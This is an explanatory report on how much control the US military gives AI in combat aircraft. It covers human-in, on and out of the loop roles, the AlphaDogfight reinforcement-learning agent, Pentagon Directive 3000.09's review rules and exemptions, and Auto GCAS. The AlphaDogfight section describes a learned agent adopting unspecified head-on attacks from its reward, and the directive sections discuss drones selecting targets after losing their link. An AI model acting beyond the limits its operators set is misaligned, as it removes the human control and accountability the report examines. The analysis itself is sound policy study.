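# How much control the US military lets AI have in combat aircraft

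## The tasks in a combat aircraft and the degrees of human control

Artificial intelligence in a combat aircraft is software that does part of a military pilot's work, from holding the aircraft steady to deciding how to fly an attack. The United States is testing and buying aircraft that such software can fly, including converted F-16 fighters and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will carry weapons and fly with crewed fighters. Some of these aircraft have fired missiles in tests. Officials at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) say that a person keeps authority over releasing weapons and that AI is meant to support pilots. Some generals and a former secretary of the Air Force expect machines to become better than people at air combat.

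Both camps could be right, because they are often talking about different tasks. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) define autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, and argue that calling a machine "autonomous" is meaningless unless the task is specified. They compare a toaster with a land mine, which both use a simple switch and run unsupervised once set, but differ in what the switch does.

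### What there is to delegate

CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends in an attack. The Air Force's well-known version is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces it to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff. That sequence covers the steps taken against a target but not flying the aircraft. A fuller list for a fighter has seven tasks.

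| Task | What it involves | Machines that do it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the aircraft flying | Holding height, speed and attitude; staying clear of the ground | Autopilots; collision avoidance that takes control when a pilot is about to hit terrain |
| Manoeuvring | Turning, climbing and closing to gain a position on an opponent | Dogfighting software, in simulators and test aircraft |
| Running sensors | Searching, following contacts, passing on the data | Radars that track contacts and cue them to the pilot |
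| Identifying a contact | Working out whether it is hostile, friendly or civilian | Computers that sort radar contacts for the pilot |
| Choosing a target | Deciding which contact to attack | The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches a wide area for enemy radars |
| Releasing a weapon | Firing at the chosen target | Aegis and Patriot air defences in their supervised modes |
| Breaking off | Abandoning an attack or leaving the fight | Weapons that end an attack they cannot complete within set limits |

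Much of this technology is decades old. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the Harpy has been able to find and attack radars by itself since the early 1990s. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts the functions differently, into mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other systems) and the machine's management of its own health. Interoperability starts to matter once several uncrewed jets fly together.

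A designer can give software any one of the seven tasks and leave the rest to people. Developers already separate flight autonomy, the software that keeps an aircraft flying safely through take-off, navigation and landing, from mission autonomy, which decides how to carry out a combat task such as an intercept. An aircraft can have both and still be unable to fire on its own. In July 2026 DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, announced flights of an "AI-controlled F-16". Engineers had automated the jet's flight controls and sensors, and a pilot on board could switch between human and AI control. This does not require the software to control weapons. CEPA, another think tank, similarly says that onboard computer vision in drones speeds up particular sub-tasks, such as navigation or target identification, but does not by default make the weapon fully autonomous.

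### One intercept, told three times

People who work on these systems describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts.

An armed uncrewed jet is patrolling over the sea when its radar picks up a contact fifty miles away. Its onboard software checks the contact's height and speed and sends the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. When no answer comes, the software classes the contact as hostile and steers the jet into position to fire a missile.

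With a human in the loop, the jet now has to wait for an operator's decision. She reviews the track, the missing reply and the software's classification at a console, then approves or refuses the shot. If she does nothing, the jet does not fire.

With a human on the loop, the jet signals that it is about to fire while an operator watches. It then fires unless she presses a button to stop it.

When the human is out of the loop, the jet fires and nobody can step in. The last human decision came earlier, when a commander sent the jet to that stretch of sea with orders about what it could attack.

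The aircraft, software and target are the same in all three cases, which differ in what happens when the person does not respond. If an enemy jams the radio link, the first jet cannot fire, the second loses its human supervisor, and the third continues as before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the expected attraction of fully autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications are poor or absent. The person's three roles correspond roughly to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons. Officials often cite a rule that a human must be in the loop, but Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy contains no such rule.

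A human "in the loop" can also have less control than the term suggests. Better sensors, weapons and communications have moved air combat beyond visual range, where opponents shoot before they can see each other. *BVR Gym* (2024), a paper on a simulator for such fights, calls this currently the most effective kind of air combat. Scharre and Horowitz describe such a shot from an ordinary crewed fighter. A computer identifies the possible target. The pilot cannot see it, even in a picture, and judges from radar data, altitude, airspeed, identification signals and a general sense of the situation. Some missiles receive the target's data before launch. Others fly to a point in space and only then switch on their seekers, so the pilot has to plan the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in view at that moment. In their example, the pilot cannot call the missile back.

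They count this as human control because a person decided which aircraft to attack, and that seems fair. But that decision is only as good as the identification it relies on, so an operator who still controls weapons release after a machine has taken over identification has less control than it appears.

The weakness of "on the loop" control is that the supervisor may not have time to intervene. By 2015 at least 30 countries had or were developing defensive systems that fire under supervision at incoming rockets, missiles or aircraft when attacks come too fast for a person to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the supervisor may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement and may only manage to stop the system before the next one. The crews of those systems sit next to the hardware and can physically shut it off, which the operator of a distant jet cannot do.

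The label also has to specify a task. DARPA describes its F-16 flights as "human-on-the-loop" because a safety pilot sits in the cockpit, watches the AI and can take back the controls. The phrase refers there to flying the aircraft, not to approving a missile launch. The same machine can also often work in more than one mode. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a description of a weapon that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as the operator prefers. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, according to Just Security, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each engagement, which would put the operator in the loop. Where the hardware allows both, an order can change the operator's role without any change to the aircraft.

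### How a learned pilot differs from an autopilot

An ordinary autopilot follows rules that programmers wrote, such as raising the nose by a specified amount if the aircraft sinks below its set height. An engineer can read the rules and work out what the aircraft will do. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), Pope, Ide and colleagues observed that autopilots and terrain-avoidance software in service all followed such rules, and attributed this to a general lack of trust in AI.

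In a learned system the behaviour comes from training on data or simulated experience. The team, most of them at Lockheed Martin, built such a system for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a DARPA competition in simulated close combat between F-16s. They used reinforcement learning, which goes roughly like this:

1. The software tries something. Fifty times per simulated second it receives numbers for its own position, speed and attitude and for its opponent's, and it sends back settings for the throttle and the control surfaces. Early on, most of what it tries is useless.
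2. The simulator scores the result. The agent does damage when its nose points at the opponent within a two-degree cone and the distance *d* is between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second is (3000 − *d*) / 2500, which gives a full point at 500 feet and a fifth of a point at 2,500.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely. Then the software tries again, through tens of thousands of fights.

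In the second step, an untrained agent hardly ever gets its nose onto the target, so it may never earn a point to learn from. The team therefore added its own rewards and penalties, with advice from fighter pilots. The agent gained points for getting behind the opponent and closing in from there, and lost them for sitting in front of the opponent's guns or flying too low. The team trained three networks on different mixtures of these, for up to a month, and a fourth that picks among the three ten times a second. The finished agent came second of eight finalists and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course by five fights to none.

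That result is striking, but the competition tested only the first two of the seven tasks. The agent had no trigger to pull, because the simulator added damage automatically whenever the geometry was right. The only other aircraft was always the enemy, and the simulator supplied its position and speed without sensor noise. Researchers have since trained software for longer-range fights as well. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) describes simulated agents that learn cooperative tactics from reward and copy expert manoeuvres from a small set of demonstrations.

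Specifying the behaviour of a learned pilot is hard because the designers write only the score, which is a proxy for what they want. For two of the three networks, Pope and colleagues left out any term for the angle from the opponent's tail. Those networks learned to attack from every side, including head on. The human pilot faced several head-on attacks, though nobody had written them into the software. A squadron might not want a real jet to attack that way, but the score did not account for this.

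Penalising an agent for a behaviour also does not guarantee that it will avoid it. The simulated fights had a floor at 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that went below it lost. The team penalised low flying, with the penalty rising steeply around 1,300 feet. Two late versions of the agent, which differed only by a day of training, each flew 300 evaluation fights. One lost three fights by breaking the floor. The other lost none that way and went to the final. But zero failures in 300 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in a hundred, and that rate applies only to opponents and starting positions like those in the test.

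Testers cannot try every possible fight. A five-minute fight at fifty actions a second contains 15,000 actions, each depending on quantities that vary continuously, against an opponent who reacts. The team also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth when it ran on a different type of graphics chip, which they suspected was due to rounding. Over thousands of steps the differences grew until some wins became losses and some losses became wins. The team fixed this by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two. The Congressional Research Service notes that Pentagon policy requires new testing when machine learning changes how a weapon system operates, but in this case the results changed because of the chip, without any further learning.

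### Performance, limits and responsibility

Arguments about AI pilots tend to conflate three questions: whether the AI fights well, whether it stays within the limits people set, and who is responsible for the result. A favorable answer to one is not evidence about the others.

In July 2026, the former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said "Let the AI do it", in remarks that Stassis (2026) reported as pitting machines against human operators. Win rates are the right sort of evidence for this claim about performance, provided the fights resemble real ones, which they may not yet do for combat beyond visual range. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was running the F-16 programme at DARPA, said the same week that many hard questions remained about how combat AI performs in the confusion of modern war and whether it can be trusted there.

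Showing that software stays within limits requires evidence about rare failures, which a high average can hide. Engineers partly address this with run-time assurance, in which a simple, well-checked monitor overrides the complicated software when the aircraft nears a safety limit. This works much better for limits that instruments can measure directly, such as minimum altitude, than for limits that depend on knowing whether a radar contact is an airliner.

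Responsibility is the one question that no flight test can settle. A common answer is to keep a human in the loop. DiNapoli cites an IBM explainer that says this helps ensure that "an actual person is accountable". Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, set a stricter standard. The operator must make an informed and conscious decision, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. The weapon must also be tested and the operator trained for the control to be effective. An operator who has five seconds to decide and only the software's label "hostile" to go on is in the loop and can be named in the report afterwards, but by this standard she has little control.

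Things can also go wrong when every machine works as designed. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a commander approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular formation of tanks, seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the drones hunt for them one by one. If their attacks then violate the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat software that selects targets and directs other weapons as an autonomous weapon itself, arguing that rules about the drone alone miss where the decision is made.

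"An AI flew the fighter" and "a human stays in the loop" can both be true of the same aircraft on the same day, and neither is very informative. To understand any aircraft, order or bill, we need to know which tasks the machine was given, which a person kept, and what evidence there was for that division.

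## What Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires of an armed aircraft

Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's rules for weapons that choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the original, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). In January 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks replaced it with a longer version, also titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Bills introduced in 2026 would turn parts of it into law.

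Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover an unarmed F-16 flown by a learned system. For an armed jet, the rules depend on whether a person or a machine selects the target, and hardly at all on which of them flies the aircraft.

### Three categories, and the task that separates them

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons are a subset that fire by themselves but let an operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual target or "specific target group" that an operator has selected.

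The Congressional Research Service notes that these categories depend on the operator's role in targeting, not on the machine's sophistication. A Harpy from the 1990s therefore counts as autonomous, while a far more advanced jet is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets a pilot has picked.

The 2023 text allows the software in a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, put selected targets in order of priority, time the shot, and guide the missile on its final stretch, as long as a person keeps the decision to select the target. Of the seven tasks in a fighter, choosing a target is the only one that this definition reserves for a person. A pilot who designates an enemy jet and lets the drone decide when to shoot has still used a semi-autonomous weapon, although the situation may have changed by the time the drone fires.

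A missile can also count as semi-autonomous when there is some uncertainty about where it will go. Missiles that lock on after launch qualify if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on.

Hicks's version drops the word "human" from "human operator" in these definitions, but this changes nothing because the glossary defines an operator as a person. Another edit may matter more. In 2012 target selection meant the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and since 2023 it has meant the "identification" of a target for engagement. Determining sounds like deciding, whereas the same glossary allows a semi-autonomous machine to identify potential targets. If a cockpit display showed one red symbol and a button marked "accept", the pilot who pressed it would presumably have selected the target, even though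 the software had already narrowed forty contacts down to one.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

In all three categories, designers must build the weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander can provide some of that involvement hours before the aircraft takes off.

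The standard requires the weapon to be designed so that people can exercise judgment. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

Neither paragraph sets a minimum time for an operator to consider a shot, limits how many jets one pilot may supervise, or specifies what the pilot must be able to see. The directive is therefore looser than Horowitz and Scharre's test of an informed and conscious decision.

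### Senior review, step by step

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three of the checks that armed systems go through, which people often confuse. A legal review, which the United States has conducted as a matter of policy since 1974, examines whether anyone could lawfully use the weapon. Test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can do. Senior review decides whether certain autonomous weapons satisfy Directive 3000.09. When the Department of Defense announced the directive's 2023 update, it described senior review as "something more" than the testing and oversight that every weapon gets.

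For a new armed jet the process would go like this:

1. The service that wants the jet works out whether it needs senior review. If the service believes that an exemption applies, it has to document that before formal development and again before fielding. In doubtful cases it can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a body of officials from across the Pentagon, for advice.
2. Before formal development, three people must approve: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to non-targets, that test plans exist and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.
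3. The service develops and tests the jet.
4. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Plans no longer suffice. The service must have demonstrated that the controls, doctrine and training support human judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Somebody also has to be monitoring for changes in data and surroundings that could cause failures.
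5. If the service later changes the algorithms, missions, environment or targets enough to fall outside the approval, it starts again at the development stage. The same goes for a substantial change in the countermeasures it expects from an enemy.

Under Carter's version the chairman of the Joint Chiefs signed in person, and a single under secretary covered both technology and acquisition.

Formal development starts at a set point in a programme, after early design work. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, and the definition expressly excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A prototype can therefore fire a missile on a test range without approval for fielding, so news of a successful shot is no evidence that senior officials have approved the weapon for combat.

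Four kinds of weapon skip senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their makers intend them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) to protect occupied bases or crewed platforms from attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
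- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

The defensive exemptions grew in 2023. Carter's version covered crewed bases and defences on board crewed platforms. Hicks's version added networked defence, in which the weapon need not be on the platform it protects, and an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Ships and bases were probably the main concern, but both additions could matter for uncrewed fighters. For example, an uncrewed jet that flies beside a crewed one and shoots, under supervision, at missiles heading for the pilot seems to be providing networked defence of a crewed platform, which needs no senior review.

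If an uncrewed jet shoots at an enemy fighter that is closing on it, the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could apply. Unlike the exemption for crewed vehicles, it has no condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. The directive leaves the meaning of "materiel" to the Pentagon's dictionary, but in the ordinary sense a fighter is equipment even with a pilot inside. In air combat each side is usually a threat to the other, so a programme office could describe many ordinary missile shots as defence. The Pentagon may well read the exemption more narrowly, but the wording does not require it to.

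In cases of "urgent military need," the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if one of the reviewing officials asks. The 2012 text did not let a waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that exception from the waiver clause, but another part of the directive still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. On paper, a weapon with a waiver must also still meet the judgment standard and the testing rules. A recent statute requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers.

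There is no public record of how this process has worked on an aircraft, and it is unclear how often the Pentagon has used it at all. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed senior review. As the outlet pointed out, either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or every one that did had received a waiver. The department has said little since, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

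### Testing, controls and training

A weapon that does not need senior review must still pass testing. Under the 2023 text, tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. The limit on area was new in 2023.

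Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior." The head-on attacks that the AlphaDogfight networks learned without instruction are a mild example.

Hicks's version requires less certainty than Carter's, which called for measures that would "ensure" these results. The newer glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which does not require restricting a weapon so much that it never fires. This is more honest, since no tester can guarantee how a learned system will behave in every fight. But the directive sets no acceptable level, though it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It is therefore unclear whether zero failures in 300 simulated fights would count as sufficient confidence.

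Learned systems are especially awkward to update. Wood and Hamilton note that they benefit from retraining on fresh data from the war zone, and that small changes in the data can shift their behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Testing one version can take longer than building the next. The directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the software on new data, but it also requires another senior review after a substantial change to the algorithms. It leaves the officials involved to decide whether retraining the same network on recent radar recordings is "substantial".

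Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, to advise at the company's discretion, so that review runs alongside development. This would probably get evidence to the reviewers sooner, but it would not settle how different a retrained AI pilot has to be before it counts as a new one.

Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, for instance because the display shows which actions the system will take and which it leaves to the operator. The system must give feedback on its status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can and cannot do, and must periodically review that training and the tactics. These requirements help prevent a familiar hazard, in which a pilot wrongly believes the system will not act without permission.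 They help less when a pilot understands the display but has only a few seconds to read it.

### What happens when the link fails

Carter's version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, including aircraft, to be designed so that, if communications were lost or degraded, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. This rule was part of the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, so a drone that did not meet it could not use the exemption to avoid senior review.

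The Department of Defense's 2023 text does not contain this rule. "Communications degradation" now appears only in the glossary, in a list of possible causes of failure.

The 2023 directive deleted the rule that a semi-autonomous drone must be incapable by design of picking its own targets after losing its link. If designers intend a jet to pick new targets when the link drops, the 2023 definitions treat this as an autonomous mode, which needs senior review unless a defensive exemption applies. The deletion mainly affects drones that pick targets contrary to their makers' intentions. The new text treats this as a failure, and makers must reduce the probability of failures to an acceptable level, whereas the old rule required them to make it impossible. An enemy with jammers will try hard to break the link and create the conditions for such a failure.

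Neither version requires a drone to stop attacking when it loses contact. If the pilot selected the target beforehand, the drone can continue the attack and still count as semi-autonomous. Just Security describes a similar case in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then adjust their flight paths without a radio signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets.

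### Four versions of one armed drone

Take a single uncrewed jet with air-to-air missiles, flying with a crewed fighter, and change only its software.

| What the drone does | Category | Senior review | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires only at a target the pilot picked | Semi-autonomous | No | Whether it has an unused mode that lets it do more |
| Picks targets inside a group the pilot approved | Semi-autonomous if the group is specific enough; otherwise autonomous | Only if the group is too broad | How far the group can change before the approval lapses |
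| Picks targets itself while the pilot can veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, unless it only defends | What counts as defence, and whether a veto can come in time |
| Picks targets itself with no link | Autonomous | Yes | How anyone could switch it off |

A drone that can attack only the targets its pilot chooses is exempt from review. A jet with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs review, even if its crews nearly always use the semi-autonomous one. But the exemption depends on what the makers "intended", and Just Security points out that some weapons that could run autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The wording would arguably exempt a jet whose software could choose targets if the Air Force did not intend to let it. Combatant commanders would need specific approval to use or modify the jet to choose its own targets, but the software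 would still be capable of it.

Under the directive's glossary, an approved group of targets can be "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" but not a general class or a particular model. A pilot can therefore approve the four fighters now on the radar, but approving every fighter of that type in the area would make the drone autonomous. Just Security's example of the scattered tank formation also applies in the air, where things happen faster. If two of the four fighters turn for home, two others arrive, and the drone loses track of them all for forty seconds, it has to work out whether the next contact it picks up is one of the original four. The directive has no rule about how sure the drone must be. A sensible rule would end the approval for any aircraft that the drone has not tracked continuously.

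The drone whose shots a human can veto needs senior review for offensive missions. For defensive ones it may be exempt if it is operator-supervised, meaning the operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. A gun firing at a stream of incoming rockets can meet that condition, because stopping it after one mistake prevents the next. The condition is harder to meet with a long-range missile, because if the first wrong shot hits an airliner, the damage is already unacceptable. A drone armed with such missiles therefore has a weak claim to the exemption, even with a veto button in the cockpit.

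The directive does not ban the drone that selects targets with no link, but the drone has to go through both stages of review if it uses missiles. Its designers would have some trouble meeting the Pentagon's principles for AI, which Hicks's version of the directive made binding on these weapons. One principle requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behaviour. Nobody can send that command to a drone that is out of contact, so the designers would presumably offer automatic limits on time and area instead. The reviewers would decide whether those limits are enough.

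### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human "in the loop". That phrase appears in neither version, and senior review would have little to approve if the directive banned weapons that select their own targets. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the update, called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive prohibits no particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Congressional Research Service writes that, "contrary to a number of news reports", US policy as a whole does not prohibit weapons that select their own targets.

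The belief persists partly because it is close to the default rule, which is that a person has to select the targets unless there is senior approval, a waiver or an exemption. Someone who hears that rule often could easily forget the exceptions.

*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 NOTUS report, quotes an unnamed Pentagon official who cited the directive as stating that a person has "always been in the loop" whenever the department uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such sentence, and it exempts some weapons that fire without anyone approving the individual shot. The official also said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with software. The directive's paragraph on the people who authorise and operate these weapons supports that claim.

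Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger gave a milder account of the directive at a 2026 forum of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). Borger is a deputy division chief in the Air Combat Command office that manages uncrewed aircraft of this kind. Aerospace America (2026) paraphrased him as saying that the directive requires humans to remain in control of lethal decisions. According to the article, autonomy can in practice help to identify threats and recommend engagements, while operators confirm that a contact is hostile and authorise weapons release.

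The account of practice describes the first drone in the table, and it fits what test pilots at the same event reported about agents that ask permission before simulated shots. But the paraphrase overstates what the directive requires. "Control of lethal decisions" is stronger than "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the text does not require an operator to confirm that a contact is hostile or approve each release. Borger may have put it more carefully. The difference still matters because the Air Force could change its practice without breaking the directive, provided the weapon passed senior review.

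Just Security errs slightly in the same direction when it says that a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It does note that the Pentagon has never directly said whether it deploys them. The directive sets out who must approve such a weapon, but only the Pentagon can say whether they have done so.

### Whether the standard is too vague

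Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that the judgment standard is vague. The wording does seem vague, since "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal or agreed definition, according to Just Security. A pilot who studies a contact for two minutes before approving a shot exercises human judgment, but so does a commander who sent twenty jets into an assigned area that morning, and officials could call either level appropriate.

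The directive deliberately leaves open what level of human judgment is "appropriate". According to a 2018 US government white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the term is flexible because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. Horowitz told NOTUS that the current version of the directive was written to adapt to new technologies.

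There is a good argument for varying the required human control with the situation. Requiring a person to approve every shot might be right for an uncrewed jet over a busy airport, but it could get the crew killed on a ship with a dozen incoming missiles thirty seconds away. A single rule loose enough for the ship would do nothing useful at the airport.

This explains why the standard should vary between weapons, but not what it means for a particular weapon, such as a jet on an intercept. Negligence law's standard of "reasonable care" is also vague, but people can find out roughly what it involves because courts publish their decisions. Senior reviews could clarify "appropriate" in the same way, so the Pentagon's secrecy about them does more harm here than the vagueness of the word. It discloses so little that an engineer, a senator or an allied air force cannot look up what the reviewers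 accepted last time.

Just Security's July 2026 article is mainly about a different problem, the definitions. It argues that people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably, and that contractors choose whichever description wins the contract. It cites the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which government forces reportedly used in Libya. The manufacturer says a human operator carries out the drone's strikes, while some analysts concluded from a UN report that it had attacked autonomously. The article recommends an update rather than an overhaul. It says the Pentagon should explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be and how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps.

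For combat aircraft, fixing the definitions seems more urgent than fixing the judgment standard, because the definitions determine whether senior officials review a weapon at all. The judgment standard governs what they look for when they do. Each service classifies its own weapons, and the working group advises when a service asks. A programme that calls its approved target groups "specific" and its missile shots "defence" could avoid senior review without anyone acting in bad faith.

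CSIS's proposal to treat target-selecting software as a weapon addresses another possible gap. A program aboard the crewed fighter could assign one enemy aircraft to each of four drones, and each drone would attack only the aircraft it was given. The definitions arguably cover this already, since an operator must be a person and no person has selected the targets. But they cover it only if reviewers treat the program and the drones as a single weapon system, because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. CSIS would extend it to any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Read literally, that might include radar trackers and route planners, and three senior officials could not review them all. Naming only the software that selects targets would be narrower and would still cover the fighter's program.

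### The overdue revision

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but does not specify what should change in the directive.

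A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to the defense secretary that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The letter also warned that an enemy could deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, to get an allied country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite, telling NOTUS that the military could be trusted to want reliable weapons.

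The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement for the January 2023 text by early December 2026, three months after the president's deadline. On 23 September, almost three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage senior review in the present tense.

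## Automatic ground collision avoidance and software that overrides the controls

US fighters already carry software that takes control from the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this to stop an aircraft from flying into the ground. It is not used to choose targets or fire weapons.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He was unconscious and did not respond to the recorded cockpit voice telling him to pull up, or to his instructor, who was watching from another jet and shouted "recover" over the radio three times. At about the third shout, the jet's collision avoidance software rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as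 Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) recount in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page adds that the pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder himself.

Crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground account for 26 percent of Air Force aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics that Lockheed Martin cites. Some of these pilots blacked out, while others lost track of which way was up or concentrated on a target for too long.

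### From terrain map to pull-up

A test team at Edwards Air Force Base described the F-35 version in a briefing, *F-35 AGCAS Testing* (Peticolas, Ascencio and colleagues, 2019). It closely follows the F-16 design, which works like this:

1. The computer reads ground heights from a stored digital map and builds a profile of the terrain that the aircraft could reach. The area it scans depends on how the aircraft is flying.
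2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It adds a safety buffer on top of the terrain and checks whether the recovery path would cut into it.
4. As long as the path stays clear, the software leaves the controls alone. In the F-35, chevrons appear on the pilot's helmet display three seconds before a recovery and close into an X when it starts.
5. When the path touches the buffer, the software takes over. An F-16 rolls to wings level and pulls up at 5 g. An F-35 can also move its own throttle.
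6. The software gives the controls back as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

Because of the second step, Auto GCAS reacts only when the jet is about to lose its last chance to avoid the ground. A jet diving at a hillside may be on a normal attack run, so a system that reacted to the dive itself would constantly interfere with the pilot.

### Why preventing crashes came third

The designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and preventing collisions third. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

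This order makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and a slightly less protective system that they leave on saves more people than a more protective one that they switch off. One pilot in a study of its development thought that a single false fly-up, a recovery when no crash was coming, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

Under the "do no harm" rule, the F-16's Auto GCAS must not act in certain conditions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, these include aerial refuelling, very low speed, an excessive angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the failure of any subsystem Auto GCAS depends on. The "do not interfere" rule means it must not activate during landing.

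Researchers in 1995 tested how late a recovery should start by having pilots fly at the ground at various speeds and angles and pull out when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured how much time the pilots had to spare, with zero meaning that the aircraft would just scrape the ground. The resulting standard was 1.5 seconds. If the software takes over with less time than that to spare, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the recovery does not count as a nuisance.

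Pilots can interrupt a recovery, trigger one themselves, or turn the system off. F-16 pilots can also switch from the normal setting to a "min" setting for low-level flying, which has thinner buffers and gives less protection. During the F-35 tests, if a recovery passed a set abort limit, pilots had orders to end it by pressing a paddle switch and then fly out by hand.

### The record since 2014

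Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* gives more than 2,000 recoveries for the 2010 project, probably including those that pilots triggered themselves. Even with no failures in 1,670 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560 under similar conditions.

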